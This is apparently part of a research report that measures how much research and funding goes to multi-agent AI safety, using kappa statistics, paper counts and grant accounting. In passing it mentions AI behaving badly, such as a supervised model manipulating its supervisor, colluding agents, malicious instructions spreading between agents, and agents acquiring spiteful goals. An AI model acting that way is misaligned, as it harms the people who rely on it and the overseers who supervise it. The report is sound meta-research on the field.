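The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa. It compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance, if each gave out every label as often as before but without looking at the papers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect".

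Recent results cover most of that range. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), language models screened papers that people had already screened for several literature reviews, and kappa between the models and the people ranged from 0.52 to 0.75. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.84, a precision of 93%, and a sensitivity of 91%. It attributes the strong result partly to an easy set of papers, most of which clearly met or clearly failed the inclusion criteria. In *When AI Meets Science* (2026), kappa between the model and the coders was 0.58 on identifying research methods from abstracts, where the coders often disagreed with each other, and 0.81 on another task.

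When people label the same records differently, no model can match them all, which limits how well it can score. In *Large language model-assisted discovery of cohorts from scientific literature* (2026), two people and a model each labelled 199 records. Their labels were compared using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity. The two people scored 0.69 against each other, while the model scored 0.82 against one of them and 0.65 against the other.

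Roytburg and Miller compared 120 of their model's decisions with those of two annotators. The model matched one annotator on 109 and the other on 113. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the annotators, but this equals 111/120, the fraction of decisions on which the annotators agreed, so it appears to be raw agreement mislabeled as kappa. If each annotator accepted half of the papers, kappa would be 0.85, which is still high.

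Silva mostly compared one model with another. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. A person then labelled only the disagreements, and sided with the study's own model on 12 of the 30 that were about keeping a paper. This check cannot find papers that both models got wrong, and models may well share mistakes. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* treats agreement between models as a sign of consistency, not an independent measure of accuracy.

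None of these studies reports how well a model recognises multi-agent safety research in particular. The closest is Silva, where the two models chose the same broad group of topics for 85% of the papers tested (kappa 0.83). But multi-agent safety was a small part of one group, so the models could have disagreed about it constantly with little effect on these figures.

### Why kappa is unstable for rare labels

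If two coders read the same 1,000 papers and disagree about ten, their kappa can be excellent or mediocre, depending on how common the label is.

| | Label fits about half the papers | Label fits about 1% of the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 495 | 5 |
| Only the first coder says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second coder says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Both coders say no | 495 | 985 |
| Observed agreement | 99% | 99% |
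| Chance agreement | 50% | 98.02% |
| Kappa | 0.98 | 0.49 |

With the rare label, each coder says no to 99% of papers. Two coders who did that at random would agree 98.02% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²), which leaves little room to improve on chance, so a small change in agreement has a large effect on kappa. If each coder picks ten of 1,000 papers, kappa is 0.49 when five of their picks match and 0.60 when six match.

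Kappa is less reliable in smaller samples. In a random sample of 100 papers, each coder might label only one as multi-agent safety. Kappa is then 1 if they choose the same paper and slightly below 0 if they don't. Even with a few hundred random papers, kappa for multi-agent safety may depend on how the coders labeled two or three of them.

Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and stays steady when one label dominates. When Silva's two models judged whether a topic was a main concern of each paper, they agreed 85% of the time. Kappa was only 0.46, but AC1 was 0.79. For a rare label, though, AC1 is misleadingly high. The coders in the right-hand column have an AC1 of 0.99, although they agree on only 5 of the 15 papers that either of them picked. Publishing all four counts is better, because readers can then work out whichever measure they want. *LLM4SCREENLIT*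 (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) recommends this for studies of how well language models screen papers.

### The arithmetic of a rare category

Accuracy, the fraction of all papers that a classifier labels correctly, is even less informative when relevant papers are rare. Madeyski and colleagues re-examined a benchmark in which 18 language models screened papers for medical reviews. One model rejected all 4,496 papers, including the 172 relevant ones, and was still 96.17% accurate.

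Even a useful classifier can badly misestimate the share of papers on a topic. If 100 of 10,000 papers (1%) are about multi-agent safety, a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% finds 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 irrelevant papers, which is 198. The observed share is therefore 278 papers, or 2.78%, nearly three times the true one. Only 29% of the flagged papers are relevant.

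If the classifier's error rates are known, the true share can be recovered from the observed one. The flagged papers are the relevant ones it caught plus the irrelevant ones it let in:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives

observed share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

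and therefore

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0078 / 0.78 = 0.01, or 1%.

The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. The next table shows what a researcher would conclude from the same 278 flagged papers after misjudging one of those rates.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
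|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% (both correct) | 1.00% |
| 80% | 99% | 2.25% |
| 80% | 97% | −0.29% |
| 70% | 98% | 1.15% |
| 90% | 98% | 0.89% |

Overestimating specificity by one percentage point more than doubles the estimated number of relevant papers, and underestimating it by one point gives an impossible negative number. A ten-point error in sensitivity matters much less. Nearly all the papers are irrelevant, so a one-point change in specificity changes the number of papers wrongly flagged by 99, about as many as there are relevant papers in the whole collection.

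If coders read 200 irrelevant papers and the classifier has wrongly flagged four, its estimated specificity is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99%. Coders would have to read about 3,000 irrelevant papers to narrow that interval to half a point either way.

Reading every paper the classifier flags is usually easier. Coders who read all 278 would find the 80 relevant ones, and the calculation would no longer need specificity. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives the correct total of 100, whereas wrongly assuming a sensitivity of 0.7 or 0.9 gives 114 or 89. Sensitivity is still difficult to estimate, because the 20 missed papers are among 9,722 unflagged ones and a random sample of 500 would contain about one. Researchers often estimate it by testing the classifier on a list of papers already known to be relevant, but such lists tend to overrepresent well-known papers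 with typical wording.

The medical benchmark shows the same problem with real papers. On the set with 172 relevant papers (3.8% of the total), one model flagged 363 papers (8.1%) and another flagged 129 (2.9%). The second model's total was fairly close partly by luck, because only 47 of the papers it flagged were relevant, and the irrelevant papers it included partly offset the relevant ones it missed. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they would have to wrongly flag only a tiny fraction of irrelevant papers before a raw count could be trusted for a category that makes up 1% of papers.

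False positives also make growth look smaller than it is. If the true share in the example doubles from 1% to 2%, the classifier flags 356 papers instead of 278, an increase of only 28%.

### Duplicates and shared credit

The same work often appears first as a preprint and later as a conference paper. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints partly to avoid counting such papers twice. This also omits recent work, so a researcher may prefer to include both and match the versions by title and authors, although titles sometimes change before publication.

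Counting a preprint and its conference version as two papers changes a topic's share if such duplicates are more or less common in that topic than elsewhere. Suppose that 60 of 100 multi-agent safety papers appear in both forms, compared with 30% of the other 9,900 papers. The count then includes 160 multi-agent safety papers out of 13,030, and their share rises from 1% to 1.23% without any additional research. Matched versions also need a single date, since a preprint from 2025 may become a conference paper in 2026.

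A different kind of double counting arises when people from several institutions write a paper together. Suppose three of the four authors work at a university and one at a company. Under full counting, each institution gets credit for one paper, so the total for all institutions exceeds the number of papers. Fractional counting gives the university 0.75 and the company 0.25. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses such author shares to compare institutions. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author gave the company as an affiliation, so the company in this example might get one paper or none.

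Fractional counting keeps the total right, but it assumes that all the authors did equal work. It also depends on knowing who the authors are. A researcher working on *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) checked 20 author records in OpenAlex, a large public database of papers, and found errors in nine. Most of the nine records had merged people with similar names.

### Why a paper is a poor unit of effort

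Even a perfect count of papers would be only a rough guide to effort. One paper may report two years of work by forty people and another a month of work by one student, yet each adds one to the total. Fractional counting doesn't help, because each paper's fractions still add up to one.

The amount of work that goes into a paper is also changing. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* covers about 138,000 computer-science papers on arXiv. Among those labeled "safety research", which may include more than AI safety, a detector estimated the rate of machine-generated text at 15.9%. The rate of review papers was 59.7%. A review can take months of careful reading, but it may involve no new experiments, and a language model can now draft one quickly. If the work needed to write a paper falls faster in one area than in others, that area's share of papers will rise even if its share of research stays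 the same.

Some research effort never becomes a paper, so a count of papers misses it however well the classifier works. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out the online forums where parts of the AI safety community discuss their work. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may not publish safety results because they would also help competitors build more capable systems, or because nobody wants to write them up. According to Juric and colleagues, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had decided by 2020 not to publish most of its research for security reasons. A count of papers would therefore miss most of its researchers' time.

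## What the paper counts show

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues counted the safety papers of three leading AI developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They found 80 from January 2022 to July 2024. Their categories included multi-agent safety, but they put none of the papers in it. The newest of those papers is now more than two years old, so the count doesn't cover recent work.

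### None of 80 company papers

They drew up eleven categories from earlier research agendas, including Critch and Krueger's, and from conversations with experts. They then read the posts on the three companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They included only papers that help with developing AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, and put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

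| Category | Papers | Share of the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
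| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Delaney and colleagues warn that the zero understates what the companies were doing. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and its staff had worked on "Melting Pot 2.0" (Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), a suite of tests for tendencies such as cooperation in groups of agents. The search missed papers like this because the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website didn't link to the paper, or the title, like that of "Melting Pot 2.0", contained none of the safety-related search terms.

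The rule of one category per paper also lowered the count for multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues treat debate between two models as a way to improve human feedback. Their discussion of robustness covers the danger that a supervised model might manipulate its supervisor, although a paper on that danger would meet the criteria for multi-agent safety research set out earlier.

Delaney and colleagues cite five examples of relevant work that their search missed. One of them, the original "Melting Pot", dates from 2021, before their window, so four remain. Adding one of these would bring multi-agent safety to 1 of 81 papers, or 1.2%. Adding all four would bring it to 4 of 84, or 4.8%, and place it fifth in the table, ahead of power-seeking and honesty.

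That figure is probably too high. Some of the four papers are coordination research, and a test of whether agents cooperate in a simple game counts as safety research only if its purpose is to find or reduce a harm. The search rules must also have excluded papers on other topics, which a fair correction would add too. If a fuller search found 40 more papers, four of them on multi-agent safety, the share would be 4 of 120, or 3.3%.

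### How large a share the zero allows

Statisticians have a standard way to read a count of zero. Suppose that a fraction p of the companies' safety papers dealt with multi-agent safety, and that the 80 papers were a random sample. The chance of finding none on the topic would be

(1 − p)⁸⁰

The chance that a random sample of 80 contains no such paper is 5% when the true share is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037, and lower when the share is higher. With 5% as the cutoff, the count is compatible with any share from zero to about 3.7%.

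The reading is doubtful because Delaney and colleagues did not draw a random sample. They collected every paper that they could find, and the ones they missed were missing partly because of their subject. Suppose that the search was only a fraction s as likely to catch a paper on multi-agent safety as a paper on another safety topic. The upper limit then becomes

0.037 / (0.037 + s × 0.963)

which is 7% if s is one half and 13% if s is one quarter. Nobody has measured s. The formula also treats the papers as independent of one another, when in fact a research group tends to write several papers on one subject. Anthropic alone wrote most of the interpretability papers. The 80 papers therefore reflect the choices of a much smaller number of teams, and one more team with an interest in agents could have changed the result.

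### What companies stand to gain

Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what reasons a company would have to work on each topic. They considered reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the company's products. They left out the values of staff and managers because it is unclear how those would affect which safety topics a company chooses.

Delaney and colleagues found that reputation and regulation give developers only weak incentives to work on multi-agent safety. People can trace harm caused by one AI system to its developer, but when the harm comes from several developers' systems acting on one another, it may not be obvious whom to blame, so each developer has less to fear for its reputation. Lawmakers have the same difficulty in writing rules for such cases. Developers might also have to test their systems together, which could raise competition-law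 concerns or expose trade secrets. Delaney and colleagues note that the law often lets companies cooperate where the public benefits, as in setting standards, and that several developers already had a joint body for safety work, the Frontier Model Forum.

Delaney and colleagues, however, expected the topic to become more relevant to companies because customers will want agents that can deal with other agents. They also pointed out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which suggests more interest among senior people at these companies than the publication record does. Even so, they named multi-agent safety, along with model organisms and safety by design, as a topic that might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities.

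This argument is about motives and includes no data on what companies spent. It also gives a stronger reason to expect little company research on multi-principal safety than on multi-agent safety in general. A company that sells a team of coding agents will lose customers if the agents pass errors to one another, so it has a commercial reason to study how they interact. It has much less reason to study how its agents affect a stranger's agents. In the detergent example, the smaller customers who could no longer afford detergent had no contract with any of the three developers.

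Google DeepMind's part in the June 2026 funding call could support either side. It shows that one of the three companies now cares about the topic, but the company offered grants, which fund roughly the outside effort that Delaney and colleagues thought necessary.

### Forty-five papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) comes closest to repeating the count on newer papers, though it covers conferences instead of companies. A language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at the leading general machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML (2019 to 2026) and NeurIPS (2019 to 2025). The model first separated papers on AI safety from papers on general capabilities, on ethics and fairness, and on truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

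Of 55,794 papers, 2,328 were about safety, and 45 of those were about multi-agent safety. That is 1.9% of the safety papers and 0.08% of all the papers. Multi-agent safety ranked ninth of the 17 topics, behind topics such as interpretability (657 papers), alignment training (457) and monitoring (53).

| Years | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 6,370 | 35 | 0.5% |
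| 2021–2022 | 9,672 | 79 | 0.8% |
| 2023–2024 | 15,524 | 471 | 3.0% |
| 2025–2026 (without NeurIPS 2026) | 24,228 | 1,743 | 7.2% |

The post gives a single total of 45 multi-agent papers for all eight years, without a yearly breakdown. In the table, 1,743 papers, three-quarters of all the safety papers, date from 2025 and 2026. Even if all 45 multi-agent papers appeared in those two years, they would make up only 2.6% of the safety papers from that period.

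That limit holds only if the model sorted the papers correctly, and the post reports no comparison with human coders. Missed papers matter more to how large the share could be, because wrongly included ones can only make the true number lower than 45. If the model found only half of the relevant papers, and all 45 it picked were relevant, the true number would be 90, still less than 4% of the safety papers.

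The count must miss some papers on interactions among AI systems, since each paper could have only one topic. A study of malicious instructions that spread between agents could easily be counted under red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), which has 286 papers. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and every economics or computer-security venue, so it misses most of the work on pricing algorithms. Topics differ in how much of their research reaches these conferences. AI control has only nine papers in the whole collection and model organisms has five. These low counts probably reflect where those researchers publish as much as how many of them there are.

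The two counts are compatible. If company papers dealt with multi-agent safety as often as the conference papers did, the chance of finding none among 80 would be (1 − 0.0193)⁸⁰, or about 21%. The zero could therefore have occurred by chance, without any special reluctance by companies.

The conference data also give an idea of how much a first-author rule can miss. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 safety papers but counted as the leading organisation on only 42. OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company papers are also becoming a poorer guide to the field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the project tracked, which include the big AI companies. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had such a link, or 16%.

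### Reviews with no category for the topic

Some well-known reviews of AI safety give no figure for multi-agent work because the reviewers did not look for it. Juric and colleagues searched the literature up to 2019 for eleven areas, including explainability, fairness, value alignment and safe exploration, but none concerned interaction among AI systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted their 383 papers into eight groups by the kind of risk addressed, from noisy data (the most common) to undesirable behaviour (the least common). They built on a DeepMind scheme that deals with risks in a single system.

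These two reviews show that the people who mapped the field in 2020 and 2023 did not think of interaction as one of its main divisions. This is weak support for the claim of neglect, much like Critch and Krueger's reading of five agendas. It does not mean that the reviews found no papers on interaction, because any paper about colluding agents in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's collection would have gone under another heading, such as undesirable behaviour or a lack of monitoring.

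### Research on testing agents

The share looks very different in research on AI agents. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on how to validate agents, meaning how to gather evidence that they behave acceptably over a whole sequence of actions. They searched five databases for papers from January 2019 to March 2026, with a last pass in September 2026, and found 4,767 distinct records. One reviewer narrowed these records and 49 papers found by other routes to 262 papers. The review then assigned each paper one main concern.

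| Main concern | Papers | Share of the 262 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 105 | 40.1% |
| Safety | 61 | 23.3% |
| Several agents | 47 | 17.9% |
| Regulation | 35 | 13.4% |
| Change over time | 14 | 5.3% |

In this literature, 17.9% of papers are mainly about groups of agents, more than nine times the conference figure of 1.9%. The two figures are compatible because they cover different sets of papers. The conference figure is a share of all safety research, most of which is about the inside of single models or how to train them. Mirto and colleagues included only papers about systems that act over several steps, and coordination among several autonomous components was one of the features that could qualify a system.

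Their numerator is different too, since the multi-agent label is based on what a paper validates, and the paper need not be about harm. Of the 47 papers, 36 contributed a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or situations on which agents get a score. A benchmark can measure harm, but it can also measure how well a team of agents does its work, which is not safety research under the rules used here. But some of the 61 papers filed under safety may study harm in groups of agents. The number of multi-agent safety papers in the collection could therefore be well below 47 or somewhat above it.

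None of the 47 papers contributed an assurance case, a structured argument that connects the claim that a system is safe to the evidence for it. Engineers write these for aircraft and railways, and anyone deciding whether to approve a marketplace full of agents might ask for one. The 105 papers on behaviour contributed none either, so the gap is not specific to groups of agents. Papers on regulation contributed 20 assurance cases, most of the total. The gap has more to do with how new this research is than with neglect of a particular part of it.

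Unusually, the review's data show how consistently two people identified multi-agent work. A second reviewer labelled all 262 papers without seeing the first reviewer's labels. Each put 47 papers in the multi-agent group, and ten of their disagreements involved that group, so they must have agreed on 42 papers and each picked five that the other did not. That gives a kappa of 0.87 for this label alone, which is very good agreement, though the label being fairly common in this collection helped.

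The share also depends on which papers are in the collection. It is 14.6% among peer-reviewed papers and 22.5% among preprints, so a review that left out preprints would find a smaller share. When Mirto and colleagues removed the papers that only IEEE Xplore had supplied, the share rose to 21.7%, so the clause on multi-agent coordination in that database's query does not seem to have inflated it. The screening is harder to check because one person did all of it and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected papers.

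### Safety's share of all AI research

Claims that multi-agent safety is neglected sometimes compare it with AI research as a whole, so the size of the whole safety field is useful context. The longest series of counts comes from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 safety articles were published from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, again about 2%. Safety articles grew by 312% over that period, but AI research also grew.

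The country tables in ETO's newest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, suggest that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. ETO lists 11,829 AI safety articles with authors in the United States, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles worldwide. For AI as a whole, it lists 459,932 articles with authors in China, or 25%, which implies about 1.84 million worldwide. Because ETO rounds its percentages, safety's share could be anywhere from 2.9% to 3.2%.

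The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks. "About 2%" could be as high as 2.5%, and ETO improved its data on authors and expanded its classification of research fields before the latest release. These figures cover only articles with an English title or abstract, and they come from a classifier that ETO says sometimes includes articles that aren't about safety.

ETO's share is lower than the conference share, which was 4.2% in 2024 and 8.3% in 2026, even though ETO uses a deliberately broader definition that includes explainability, bias and most work on robustness. Much of the difference must come from the denominator, because ETO counts every kind of AI article. About a tenth of those articles apply AI to medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, and few such papers appear at the three conferences.

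ETO's safety total may also leave out some research on interactions among AI systems. The definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes work on AI systems that interact or coordinate with "humans or other non-AI agents", but it doesn't list interaction with other AI agents. The list is not meant to be complete, so a coder could still include such a paper as research on alignment or monitoring. But the definition also requires that a harmful side effect follow "directly and proximately" from what a deployed system does. A careful coder might exclude a paper about three agents that cause a price spiral by reacting to one another, because no single system caused it directly.

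Multiplying ETO's 3% by the 1.9% from the conferences would not give a reliable estimate of multi-agent safety's share of all AI research, because the two percentages are based on different definitions of safety research. The figure of 0.08% for the conferences is more reliable because one classifier produced both its numerator and its denominator, but it applies only to those conferences.

### Growth

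It is hard to tell whether multi-agent safety research has kept pace with multi-agent research in general, because there is little evidence on how fast the latter has grown. The monthly number of papers in cs.MA, the arXiv category for multi-agent research, more than doubled between January 2021 and May 2023. But comparing two single months can mislead, since researchers post more papers around conference deadlines. Full-year counts would be a better guide.

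ETO's "autonomy" topic covers self-driving technology, collaborative and multi-agent systems, and related subjects. It contains about 23,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 and grew 165% over that period. The country figures can be compared with those for safety research in the same database over the same years.

| Growth in articles, 2019–2024 | Authors in China | Authors in the United States |
|---|---|---|
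| All AI research | 119% | 35% |
| Autonomy, including multi-agent systems | 268% | 28% |
| AI safety, broadly defined | 365% | 66% |

In both countries, safety research grew faster than research on autonomy. In the United States, autonomy research also grew more slowly than AI research as a whole. But autonomy is a poor stand-in for multi-agent research. Bosch, BMW and Honda are among the companies that publish the most on it, so a lot of it must concern cars. The figures also stop at the end of 2024, and most research on agents built from language models is newer. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 209 date from 2025 or later.

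In their review, multi-agent papers made up 8 of the 53 papers from before 2025 (15%) and 39 of the 209 since then (19%). The number of multi-agent papers rose almost fivefold, but their share rose by only four percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few early papers. Research on validating groups of agents seems to have grown about as fast as research on validating agents in general, which has grown very quickly.

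The total of 45 conference papers on multi-agent safety proper is consistent with two very different histories. If the topic had stayed at 1.9% of safety papers, it would have grown as fast as safety research did, with about two of the 45 papers dating from 2019–2022 and 34 from 2025–2026. If it had grown only as fast as the conferences, about 13 would date from 2019–2022 and 19 or 20 from 2025–2026. Its share of safety papers would then have fallen from 11% to about 1%, even though the number of papers rose. In the first case, researchers would have responded to the warnings about interacting systems about as strongly as to other worries about AI safety. In the second, nearly all the new effort in safety would have gone to other topics.

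## Counting the money

Grants show new effort sooner than papers do, but they are harder to add up. Funders award grants in different currencies and over different periods, and a press release usually gives the maximum a programme may spend, which can be far more than it pays out.

### An estimate in circulation

A figure of 5% for the area's share of safety funding already circulates online. It comes from EA Crux Project's *Safety Research Allocation Model*, a wiki article on who funds AI safety research and what they fund. The article gives 15% as the optimal share and $70 million as the shortfall. It also puts current funding for "multi-agent dynamics" at less than $20 million a year.

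Those figures contradict each other. If ten percentage points are worth $70 million, the total is $700 million, and 5% of that is $35 million, not $20 million. The $700 million doesn't look like a mistake, because two other areas that are ten points short also have gaps of $70 million, and two that are seven points short have gaps of $50 million. It also matches the low end of the article's 2024 estimates for companies, universities, governments and non-profits, which add up to between $700 million and $1.22 billion. But the opening paragraph gives a figure of only about $100 million a year for safety research "across sectors".

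| Figure in the wiki article | What it implies for multi-agent safety per year |
|---|---|
| 5% of about $100 million (opening paragraph) | $5 million |
| 5% of $700 million (funding gaps, low end of the sector estimates) | $35 million |
| 5% of $1.22 billion (high end of the sector estimates) | $61 million |
| Separate estimate for "multi-agent dynamics" | Under $20 million |

The 15% target is no more reliable. The optimal shares for the article's seven research areas add up to 120%, so funders could not meet them all. Also, 15% of $700 million is $105 million, but the article elsewhere estimates the need at $60–80 million.

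EA Crux Project cites the research priorities of FHI, an Oxford institute, and "expert elicitation" as the basis for its shares, but doesn't name the experts or report their answers. The article also gives a second 5% figure, for the share of industry's effort that goes to multi-agent dynamics, and attributes it to the research portfolios of Anthropic and OpenAI. However, Delaney and colleagues put none of those companies' papers under multi-agent safety. The academic sources at the end of the article are a governance agenda, a survey of the AI workforce and a company's statement of its priorities, none of which lists grants by topic. The 5% is therefore a guess. It could still be about right, but repeating it adds no evidence.

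### From a list of grants to a yearly figure

A better figure has to start from actual grants. The steps have a fixed order: list the grants, decide which ones count, spread each over the years it covers, remove double-counted money, and divide by a total. The first three steps already cause problems with five grants.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) listed the amounts and years of five recent grants. The table converts the amounts to dollars at $1.26 to the pound and ten Swedish kronor to the dollar, and assumes equal spending in each calendar year.

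| Project | Whole grant | Part for 2025 | Multi-agent safety research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that adapt quickly to new teammates (New York University, 2024–2025) | $151,000 | $75,500 | Probably not; mainly coordination research |
| AI support for humanitarian negotiators (Harvard, 2024–2027) | $213,700 | $53,400 | No; the AI helps people negotiate |
| Agents that acquire goals such as spite (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025–2026) | $93,700 | $46,800 | Yes |
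| Measuring how well AI systems can coerce (Uppsala, 2025–2026) | $64,000 | $32,000 | Unclear; the victims may be people |
| Risks to international peace from interacting agents (SIPRI, Stockholm, 2025) | $37,300 | $37,300 | Yes |
| All five | About $560,000 | $245,000 | |

Only a third to a half of the 2025 money meets the safety rule, even though this funder exists to support research on cooperation in AI. Counting its whole budget as multi-agent safety research would overstate its spending on that research by a factor of two or three.

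How the grants are dated matters about as much. Counting each of the five grants in the year it started gives $365,000 for 2024 and $195,000 for 2025, a fall of nearly half. Spreading them over their terms instead gives $129,000 for 2024 and nearly double that, $245,000, for 2025. Neither change is a real trend, because the list covers only recent grants and the Cooperative AI Foundation had made four more in 2025 that it had not yet published.

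The sum excludes endowments, because a foundation may draw on an endowment for decades, and only the money it withdraws in a given year pays for that year's research.

Fellowships raise a different problem, because the funder may pay for only a small part of the work. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the top-ranked fellows get up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, for up to three years. In the foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, new fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and minor equipment grants, but no tuition or living stipend.

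In a count of money, this will appear as a sharp drop per student. The amount of research may not fall much, since a doctoral student with a university stipend works on the same thesis either way. The cost has moved to another budget, which a search for "cooperative AI" grants won't find. The old and new terms also overlap, because a student who joined in 2026 could draw the living allowance until about 2029.

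### Counting each dollar once

Five organisations announced the June 2026 funding call: the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org (Google's charitable arm) and ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Adding up their announcements would count one $10 million fund five times, for a total of $50 million. Few people would make that mistake with five press releases from the same day, but it is much easier to make a year later, once each partner has listed its contribution under one of its own programmes. Google DeepMind writes that the call also advances two Schmidt Sciences programmes and ARIA's Scaling Trust, so some of the money could already be in those budgets. None of the partners states in its announcement how much each one is paying.

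The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, has a similar problem. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $7.5 million for independent alignment research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, this money went into the Project and brought its total to over £27 million ($34 million). Adding the two figures counts OpenAI's money twice and gives $41.5 million, which is 22% too much. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists other backers, including Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, Anthropic and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. Any of them may also report its contribution separately.

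The same money can also be counted twice when one institution passes it to another. Ventsias (2026), in *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*, reports that a four-university institute called TRAILS gave five teams just over $515,000. TRAILS runs on a $20 million award from two US agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the seed grants may well be part of that award. Ventsias (2026), in *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*, describes a five-year Defense Department award of $7.5 million, of which the University of Maryland gets up to $1.4 million. Adding the university's maximum share to the full award would give a total of $8.9 million instead of $7.5 million.

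Counting money only where researchers spend it, and ignoring earlier transfers, avoids double counting. This requires matching grants by recipient, title and dates, because one recipient can have several separate grants. The Institute for Decentralized AI, for example, has money from both ARIA and the AI Safety Fund, but the grant titles describe two different projects, so both grants belong in the count.

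### The June 2026 call

Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gives the budget as "up to $10m", which is a maximum. The partners could fund ten awards of $1 million or 33 of $300,000, or they could find too few good proposals and spend less. They expected to announce awards in autumn 2026, but no public list had appeared by early October, so the amount awarded is still unknown.

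Even a published list would not settle the yearly figure. Projects last one to two years, and Schmidt Sciences pays for large multi-year projects as a series of one-year gifts, with later years "not assured". So a two-year, $1 million project might appear as $1 million in an announcement and $500,000 in the first year's accounts. The next table assumes every project starts on 1 November 2026 and spends at a steady rate.

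| What the partners award | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, all for one-year projects | $1.7 million | $8.3 million | – |
| $10 million, all for two-year projects | $0.8 million | $5.0 million | $4.2 million |
| $5 million, all for two-year projects | $0.4 million | $2.5 million | $2.1 million |

Over the first twelve months, the three rows come to $10 million, $5 million and $2.5 million, but it would be wrong in all three cases to say that the area "received $10 million in 2026".

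The call's scope rules do make its awards easier to classify. Nearly every award should be multi-agent safety research, and most should be multi-principal. The money may also fund more research than the same sum elsewhere, because Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs (the university's charge for buildings and administration) at 10%.

### ARIA's larger and vaguer programme

ARIA has a much bigger budget for work on agents that deal with one another. Its *Scaling Trust* describes a programme of nearly £50 million ($63 million) meant to let AI agents "coordinate securely" for people. One track is an arena for open competitions with a prize pool of several million pounds, another pays for open-source tools, and a third for fundamental research.

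Very little of that money appears in contracts yet. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists the contracts and grants above £25,000 that ARIA signed from April to June 2026. The only one labelled Scaling Trust pays an events company £27,800 for community building. This is probably because of timing, since ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) set a deadline of 24 March. By early October, ARIA's *Funded projects* named seven tooling projects and mentioned two theory teams, but gave no sums. The call offered £100,000 to £3 million each, so nine teams could cost between £0.9 million and £27 million in total.

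The agency also plans a £10 million rolling call over 48 months, which Scaling Trust will share with another programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA warns that it has not committed to anything in its pipeline. If Scaling Trust also spends its full £50 million over four years, it will spend £12.5 million a year, or about $15.8 million. Over three years, it would spend $21 million a year.

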